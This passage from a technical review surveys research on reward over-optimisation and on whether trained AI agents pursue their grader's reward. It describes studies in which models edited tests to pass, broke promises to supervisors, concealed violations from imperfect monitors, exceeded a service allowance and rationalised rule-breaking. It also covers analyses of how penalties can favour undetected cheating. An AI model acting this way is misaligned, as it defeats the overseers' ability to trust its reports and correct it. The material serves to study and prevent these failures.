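The least realistic assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that one future is good would give no information about another that differs by a single word in an email. Reward models are useful because they generalise between similar cases.

A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the designer sort outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward. Attainability then means the chance that the agent can reach a given group. The paper argues that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they always are, the requirement in the example stays at 2.3 million bits.

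The required information can also be much smaller. If each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome is independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent can reach a given group 63% of the time and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits. Real environments probably lie between these extremes, so the theorem does not determine how much information a designer needs in practice.

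The theorem also assumes that the outcomes an agent can attain are unrelated to what people want. This assumption is more plausible for an agent that could remake the world than for one with limited reach, which mostly chooses among futures that resemble the present, and people have spent centuries shaping the present to suit them.

Finally, the designer fixes the objective in advance. A designer who keeps watching the agent can correct the proxy, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues consider this kind of continual learning a promising remedy, but their theorems don't cover it. They also leave open whether a model that stops learning before deployment behaves like a maximiser at all.

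### Why a little optimisation can help

The same paper proves a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for moving away from them. If some of those policies are better than others in the true environment, then for any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and optimisation level beats the contemporary value.

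The reason is easiest to see from the slope of the curve. Because a KL penalty leads to an exponentially reweighted base, differentiating the expected true reward by the strength of optimisation gives

slope = covariance of proxy reward and true reward,

calculated over the choices the agent currently makes. A proxy that is even slightly informative about the starting choices has a positive covariance there, so the first small step helps. In the five-outcome example, the covariance is 0.10 at the base, about zero at strength 6, where true reward peaks, and −0.02 at strength 10.

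The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how to find the right level. Finding that level requires independent evidence about the true reward, as it does for HedgeTune.

### Redefining catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues later criticised their second baseline because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would do. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, from November 2026, they replace it with the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and follows the simplest possible rule. They give the example of a city in the game Minecraft. Filling every cell with a random block, or with air, takes a very short program and leaves no city. That outcome is far worse than doing nothing but much better than what a malicious agent could do, such as building the city its designer would most detest.

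The new first baseline is the value if nobody deploys the agent. Performance is then η-catastrophic if it is at most

η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In a small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent design with an expected return of 3.9 therefore undoes half of the benefit of human activity, so η is 0.5. A robot that breaks one vase does some harm, but its η would be tiny. The earlier theorem still holds after the change of baseline, because under its assumptions any outcome chosen without regard to preferences has the same expected reward.

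*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher definition, under which a proxy is catastrophic if every way of optimising it drives human value to its lowest possible level as optimisation increases without limit. The paper's theory doesn't assume independent rewards. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train it is, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. A proxy that gets the first three values right but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about only one state in four, yet strong optimisation leads to the crash.

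Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, any error tolerance that permits even one wrong value also permits a catastrophic proxy. Ten switches have 1,024 configurations, so a catastrophic proxy could be right about 99.9% of them. Perfect states offer some protection. Because nothing can score above 1, a catastrophic proxy has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate a worst state. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, that takes 100 errors.

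These theorems show that a proxy with a low average error rate can still be dangerous to maximise. They do not show that training is likely to produce such a proxy. Giving a train crash the top score is a very specific mistake, and testers would look for it early.

### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

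Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with coefficients α and β that depended on the method and the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 draws, and returns to zero at d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 draws and then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000.

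Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so this measure can't be used to tell which of two methods optimises harder. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

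Methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### When the curve does not turn down

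An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause a decline. A constant error, as Wahi notes, leaves the ranking of answers intact.

Random noise alone may not cause a decline either. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both have bell-shaped distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true reward, because half of its apparent advantage is noise. Stronger selection therefore still raises true reward, but only half as much as it raises the proxy. Gao and colleagues concluded that the declines they saw must have come from noise that doesn't fit these assumptions or from another kind of error.

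Optimising a proxy reward does not lower expected true reward if each answer's proxy reward is its average true reward given all the feedback, and the set of available answers gives no further information about true reward. Expected proxy reward and expected true reward are then equal, so raising one raises the other. Trained reward models do not guarantee this equality, particularly for unusual answers.

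Even good calibration doesn't settle the dispute with Marklund and colleagues, which depends on how much of what people already have is missing from the score. In their model, the present world is good in ways that the proxy doesn't measure, so an agent can abandon it for a higher-scoring outcome even though the proxy's estimates are right on average across outcomes.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* distinguishes four shapes for the curve of true reward: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline. Its theorem states that true reward changes direction at most once under best-of-n and other methods that steadily shift probability towards higher proxy scores.

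That is too strong for the arbitrary true rewards that the theorem allows. Suppose the answers ranked between the top 10% and the top 0.1% by proxy score are good, those from there to the top 0.001% are bad, and the very highest are good again. All other answers are bad. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is then:

| Draws | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 30 | 93% |
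| 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99% |

The claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A developer who finds a peak can't assume this condition holds, so results from moderate optimisation are weak evidence about much stronger optimisation.

### How far more feedback helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, bell-shaped true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the original model, the gain in true reward is at most

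σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the system isn't making full use of its feedback. Once K exceeds the other term, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit errors in the proxy. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons achieves a gain of the same order.

The rule suggests that K should grow with log(pM). For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons support roughly ten times as many draws. But the extra gain is small, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

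To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score it reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A formula based on log M did about as well, at 99.0%, but did slightly worse for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

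This is good evidence that feedback has steeply diminishing returns when the comparisons are chosen in advance. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They didn't train a model against the proxy or use human judges, and they leave both to future work, along with comparisons chosen in response to what the system does.

### Avoiding sharp peaks

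Better training methods may let a model withstand more optimisation against the same proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that reward hacks often sit on narrow peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a judging model might score a wrong answer highly because of one odd piece of formatting, and a slight change to the answer would lose the high score. If true reward varies smoothly, two very similar answers with very different proxy rewards can't both be scored accurately.

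Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

expected proxy reward − γ × (length of its gradient)².

The gradient measures how steeply the expected reward changes as the model's parameters change, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. To estimate the penalty's effect, the software slightly changes the parameters along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one experiment, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

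The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from an exact check or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and acted as a judge, scoring from 1 to 5.

| Training | Exact check, 0.5B model | Exact check, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
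| No restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no restraint, the larger model ended up far worse than before training. Models fooled the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty in every column of the results table. With a learned reward for general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers was 59.2% with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no restraint.

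Making the reward more accurate still helped more than improving how it was optimised. For both model sizes, unrestrained training on the exact check beat training on the judge's scores with gradient regularisation.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong throughout. A judge that rated every kind of long answer highly might create such a region, and the error would then not show up in the size of the gradient. Their mathematical argument also assumes that actions vary continuously, but text is discrete.

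### Which alternatives have faced rising pressure

Researchers have tested only some of the alternatives under stronger optimisation or with more powerful agents. The pessimistic correction in *From Curiosity to Caution* most directly addresses the over-optimisation curve, because it removed the decline in best-of-n performance, though only on one kind of task with exact answers. Ensembles have often reduced over-optimisation too. But repaired rewards failed under longer training in the insulin task, and quantilizers beat imitation in only one of three games. Assistants trained to empower a user harmed bystanders in fewer layouts when they had the most control than when they had the least.

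The evidence is thinner for the other proposals. Dima and colleagues did not test whether harm left out of the objective grows as an agent with an aspiration set becomes more capable, and the main tests of attainable utility preservation used small grids. Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA on a much stronger agent that looks for ways to impress the overseer in a single step. The work on maximum occupancy had no task score to over-optimise, so a comparable test would check whether stronger agents did more harm.

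A decisive experiment would give every method the same flawed proxy and the same amount of human feedback in a simulated company or power grid. Independent experts, whose judgements were not used in training, would score the results against a baseline in which the system is left alone. The researchers would then increase model size, training time and the number of samples drawn well past the point where true reward first peaks.

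They would also need to vary how many different situations the agent might face after the designer had fixed the objective. With independent rewards, the feedback needed to stay above the baseline should grow in proportion to that number. If the required feedback levelled off because reward models generalised to new situations, the case for careful specification would be much stronger. If it kept growing, designers would have good reason to prefer whichever alternative needed the least feedback to stay above the baseline.

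## Whether agents pursue the task or the reward

The theorems about imperfect objectives assume an agent that maximises whatever reward its designer chose, but trained agents don't always do that. The sphere-visiting agent, for instance, kept following its partner while its reward fell. If most trained agents pursue something other than their reward, designers who look for an objective that is safe to maximise are working on the wrong problem. But agents may learn to pursue whatever earns reward from their grader, which is the test, program, model or person that scores their output in training. Replacing one score with another might then change little.

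### Reward as a shaping force

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known case against treating reward as the agent's goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can have only one, and expects that reinforcement learning will mostly not produce such agents.

The argument starts from the fact that when an action earns reward, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that similar situations lead to similar actions. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network's computations at that moment mostly concern rubbish, grasping and bins, so training strengthens those. It can't strengthen a habit of acting for the sake of the button if the robot has never acted that way. A robot that later works out what the button does might even avoid pressing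 it, because the reward would train it to press the button instead of picking up rubbish.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for agents that get anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that pursue reward, agents that pursue the goal and agents that pursue red things. Proofs that some algorithms find the reward-maximising policy don't show that real agents will pursue reward, since they require the agent to try every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

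On this view, designers should "stop worrying" about finding objectives that are safe to maximise and ask which habits of thought a schedule of rewards will build. Some evidence suggests that rewards can build good habits. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond those scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others.

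Turner acknowledges two gaps in the argument. Training on a very broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, because reward is what the tasks have in common. The essay also doesn't analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Most commercial AI agents now start from such a model and are trained on a very broad range of tasks. Pretraining text includes discussion of tests, graders and rewards, so the model can already think about them before its first reinforcement learning task, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

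### Why tracking the grader pays

The opposing argument is that working out what the grader rewards is a useful strategy in almost every training task. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, and in five of them the grader rewards something other than what the developers intended. A model that always does the intended task earns 0.95 on average, and one that always satisfies the grader earns 1. They behave identically on the other 95 kinds, so more training on those wouldn't favor either model.

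A model could also earn a reward of 1 by using five separate tricks, without any general focus on the grader. Skipping difficult tests, for example, can be a simple habit. But a model that works out how it is graded can also do well on unfamiliar tasks, where those tricks may not apply. This advantage grows as training becomes more varied.

*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework that makes the disagreement easier to state. In this framework, a model may act from any of several motives, and rewarding an action strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of the others. The effect spreads to similar tasks. The result of training therefore depends on which motives were already present and how much reward each one leads to, both of which can be measured, at least in principle.

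### Why cheating alone doesn't settle it

Some agents cheat because they are determined to finish the task, so cheating alone does not prove that an agent pursues reward. *Unfinished-Bench*, a 2026 test of agents in realistic work environments, examined 1,016 cases in which an agent broke a rule in the documentation. The agent had retrieved the rule in 99.1% of them. In a judged sample of these violations, agents gave the user's goal as their reason 83% of the time. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause, but these cases can be explained without assuming that the agents cared about the grader.

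*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of seven models usually cheated to pass the test, in 88% of runs overall. After the researchers added one sentence to establish whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

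This seems to suggest that the agents wanted to do the task and had misunderstood it, but a model that cared only about its grade could have taken the sentence as a hint about the grading. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change what a model believes about the grader without also changing what it believes about the user's wishes.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test. One model, for example, chose the user's preference because it reasoned that the real graders would reward that.

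Their method uses synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and textbooks, written as though a false claim were true. It works as follows:

1. Pick a harmless choice of coding style, such as building a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a loop.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
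3. Train another copy on documents in which those preferences are reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the copy taught that the grader prefers them, minus the rate in the other copy. Rates of 70% and 30% give a gap of 40 points, which means the copies lean towards the grader's preference. The gap is negative if they follow the users instead. About 4,600 documents describe each party's preference, but none shows an AI acting on it, so the model can't simply imitate what it reads.

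Putting the two parties in conflict is essential. In early trials, the researchers taught models about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership did too, and started using them. Likewise, a model that serves users but has been taught only about the grader could follow the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

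The researchers checked the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but the method is less well validated for models that mainly serve users.

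### Promises in the o3 run

The main experiment used four saved versions, or checkpoints, from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

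On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some longer ones.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

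| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty stopped almost all the promise-breaking, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

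The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour, measured on comprehensions in short Python tasks, from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the models more attentive to graders in general.

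A model can seek reward without cheating. In an example from OpenAI's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### How far the measurements go

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because the trend comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that finished models receive.

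In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* applied the same method to a different model and did not find the effect. The model was Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. The method may also have failed, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

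Olmo does seem to become more aware of tests with more reinforcement learning. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of this training. The longer-trained version mentioned being under evaluation roughly twice as often. This doesn't contradict the failed replication, because a model can notice a test without trying to please the grader.

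Another weakness is that the method relies on fine-tuned copies to draw conclusions about the original model. Fine-tuning might change more than the intended belief, and more capable models might detect that the belief was planted. The experiments also measure only behaviour, though evidence from inside models is starting to appear. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

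Some of the late checkpoint's choices match Turner's description of a reward optimiser. When the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, the checkpoint usually gave up on finishing the task, and in the odd-number example it ignored the user's request. But Turner's definition requires a model to choose this way reliably, and the size of the effect varied between tasks. The method also can't show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

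An intermediate view, raised in the discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), is that o3 aims to "solve the task" in certain coding settings but wouldn't seize control of its own reward signal if it could. On this view, the task it pursues is still closer to what the grader scores than to what people intend, which may be dangerous for similar reasons. The measurements are compatible with this view if "the task" means whatever the grader scores, but the researchers did not test whether a model would tamper with its reward signal.

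### Penalties and the monitor

If behaviour follows what the grader rewards, developers might add a penalty for breaking safety rules. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives when an imperfect monitor decides whether the penalty applies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that completing a mission earns 1 and the monitor catches 20% of violations. The agent succeeds 40% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them.

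| Penalty | Violations caught | Expected reward within the rules | Expected reward for violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Raising the penalty to 3 makes obeying more rewarding than disobeying, until the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor. More training can therefore make the agent less safe. Baum argues that such training also leads an agent to treat rules as obstacles instead of evidence about what people want. Inverse reward design is meant to produce the opposite attitude.

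A penalty can also change which kind of cheating earns the most reward. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) presents a model in which concealment lowers the agent's return but makes detection less likely. Suppose successful cheating earns 1, concealing it subtracts 0.1 whether or not the agent is caught, and a monitor would catch 80% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating. With no penalty, open cheating earns 1 and concealed cheating earns 0.9. If the agent forfeits the reward of 1 when caught, open cheating earns 0.2 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.7, so concealed cheating becomes the best option on a task the agent can't solve honestly.

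Hochberg considers two other remedies. Giving no reward for cheating works in the model, but it requires a grader that cheating can't fool. Rewarding the agent for admitting that it can't do a task works only if the reward exceeds the 0.7 that concealed cheating earns. An agent that could solve the task with effort worth 0.4 would then do better to claim that it couldn't, unless someone checked.

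Models with safety training face the same incentives. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) compares a model that always obeys with one that obeys only when someone would notice a violation. Both receive the same penalties, but the second earns more reward from the task, so nothing in the reward favours the first. Networks may be biased towards simple policies, which would favour unconditional obedience. But pretrained models can already infer a good deal about whether they are being observed, which makes the conditional policy easy to learn.

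Rewarding models for breaking rules seems to teach them to argue their way around those rules. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow written principles, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests. The models remembered the principles but interpreted them so narrowly that they no longer applied. A monitor could catch this reasoning in the models' written thoughts. But when the later training rewarded cheating on tests instead, the earlier training in principles may have made rule-breaking harder to spot.

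### Profitable shortcuts

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested agents on tasks that could all be completed within explicit rules, though in some of them breaking a rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one of these, the agent could finish more work by exceeding its allowance for an outside service. In another, it could raise its reported score without doing the repairs that the score was supposed to measure.

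A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, learned these shortcuts quickly. Only a quarter of its training tasks on the outside service contained a conflict, but after 128 updates it committed violations that increased its reward in 97.9% of test runs. The reward in the service task accurately reflected the extra work the agent did, but didn't cover how the agent was allowed to do it. In the reporting task, scores rose while repairs declined.

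Shen reduced violations by subtracting 1 from the reward whenever the record of a run contained any violation. On 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the required evidence changed along the way, the model trained with this penalty completed 89.1% safely, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone, and both did all the real work. The safer model also adapted when the instructions allowed more, so it had not simply learned to refuse to use the service. Adding the penalty only after a model had learned the shortcuts removed some of the violations but not all.

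These results are better than we would expect from Dong and colleagues' experience with larger penalties, and they don't contradict Baum's analysis. The simulator recorded every violation, so the model gained nothing by hiding one. Developers rarely have such a complete record outside a simulator. The results also fit both accounts of what agents pursue, because training could have strengthened either a habit of exceeding allowances or a general interest in the score.

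### What follows for the alternatives

Turner's argument is weak when applied to agents that consult their objective each time they act. The aspiration-set algorithm, the planning version of AUP and a quantilizer that samples and ranks options all evaluate actions directly against the objective the designer wrote, so changing that objective changes what the agent pursues. If a language model generates the options, however, its learned motives can still influence which ones the agent considers.

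Most other alternatives also train a network with some score, and each gives a reward-seeking network a different target. With an inferred or repaired reward, the target is the reward model, including any error that every model in an ensemble shares. Pessimism lowers uncertain scores during training, but it doesn't make the trained network unsure about what people want. An assistant trained to empower people could learn to raise the estimate of their influence rather than their actual influence. Reward-robust training makes the target harder to exploit. Penalties for side effects work only as well as the estimates or reports they rely on. Under MONA, the target is the overseer's approval of the current step.

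Quantilizing and distribution matching limit how strongly training can favour any behaviour, including pursuing the reward instead of the task. Their supporters seldom mention this advantage. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make such behaviour at most ten times as common as it is in the base distribution. An exponential target of strength 6 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by only about 1.35 if the first earns 0.05 more reward. The very weak KL penalties common in language-model training offer little such protection. Even a strong limit helps only if such behaviour is rare in the base model.

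Agents that only explore have no task score to pursue instead of the task, so this problem arises when someone adds one. Imitation doesn't use a score, but the imitator can learn behaviour that another model acquired by training on one. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained three models on the answers of a model that had learned to rationalise breaking a rule, and all three learned to do the same. This could happen even when none of the examples involved a violation.

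An experiment that gives every method the same flawed proxy could also track the grader gap if each method trains a copy of the same pretrained model. The documents would have to describe where each method's score comes from, such as an overseer or an estimate of influence. A copy deliberately trained to please its grader would show whether the test can detect reward-seeking in that model, which would make a result like Olmo's easier to interpret.

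If the gap grew equally under every method that uses a score, changing the objective would not have changed what the agent pursues. If it grew more slowly under quantilizing or approval, those methods would have an advantage that ordinary performance tests miss. A gap near zero everywhere would support Turner, though researchers would still need to find out what the agents were pursuing instead. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to calculate which training pressures make a given trait more common. Using this method on the same copies could help show whether the score or some other part of training had widened the gap.
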